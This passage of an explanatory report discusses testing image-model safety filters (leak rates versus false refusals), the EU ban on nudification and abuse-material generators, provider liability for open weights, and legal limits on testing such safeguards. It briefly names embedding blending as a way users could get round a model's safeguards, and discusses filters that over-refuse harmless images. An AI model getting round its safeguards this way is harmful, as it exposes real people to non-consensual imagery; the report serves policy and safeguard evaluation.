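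Testers could report how often a filter refuses harmless images along with its leak rate. If moving the filter's cut-off from $t = 0.6$ to $t = 0.4$ halves the leak rate, they should also run ordinary product photographs, medical drawings and news scenes through both versions and count the additional refusals.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

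The ban comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Its explanatory recitals distinguish systems built for this purpose from general ones. A provider may not put a general system on the market if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt filters and output controls, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

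The word "demonstrably" gives providers a reason to measure leakage, but the recitals set no acceptable rate. It is also unclear what counts as reproducible. With open weights, the same embedding and starting noise produce practically the same picture each time, whereas on a hosted service the same prompt might produce a prohibited picture once in 16 attempts. The safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Blending embeddings leaves the weights unchanged but requires access that ordinary users lack, so lawyers could dispute whether it counts as a significant technical modification.

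The same question came up for open models before the law passed. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final text partly reflects this position. When users circumvent a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures, but only reasonable ones, and the recitals name open-source release as a circumstance to consider. A hosted service can change its filters within hours, but a provider cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may settle some of these points.

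The law is more lenient toward users than suppliers. It prohibits users from deliberately making such images with a system, but not from producing one by accident. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It allows non-realistic artistic nudes, medical uses, and fitting-room applications that don't expose intimate parts. A provider that blocks all sleepwear therefore goes further than this ban requires.

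### Legal limits on testing

The law also restricts how safeguards against child sexual abuse material can be tested. Kale and colleagues, who write mainly about the United States, explain that intentionally generating such images is illegal there, even to test a safeguard. With narrow exceptions, developers may not possess the material or train on it either. Reporting hotlines may possess it and use it to train detectors, but may not generate it. Law enforcement agencies may do all three, but often lack the money or expertise to test image models.

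Almost no one can therefore measure the leak rate directly. There are also no public benchmarks for detectors, so outsiders can't check the error rates that any estimate would depend on. Friedrich and colleagues excluded illegal material from training and testing, and warn that their rates are not evidence about it.

Developers either avoid such tests or use harmless stand-ins, as Kale and colleagues did with hair colour and glasses. A stand-in can show whether a method blocks a combination of concepts in principle, but not how often the prohibited combination would leak, because the model may have learned the two sets of concepts from different amounts of data and the safeguards may respond to them differently.

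Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions run limited tests under secure conditions. They also call for research into audits that don't produce an image, such as examining the model's internal activity before denoising is complete. Li and colleagues' detector works at that stage, but they trained it on examples of each type of harm, which the law makes difficult here.

The new EU regulation allows some testing. Its ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, and the recitals include legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban. Whether a laboratory may run such a test therefore depends on the country where it works.
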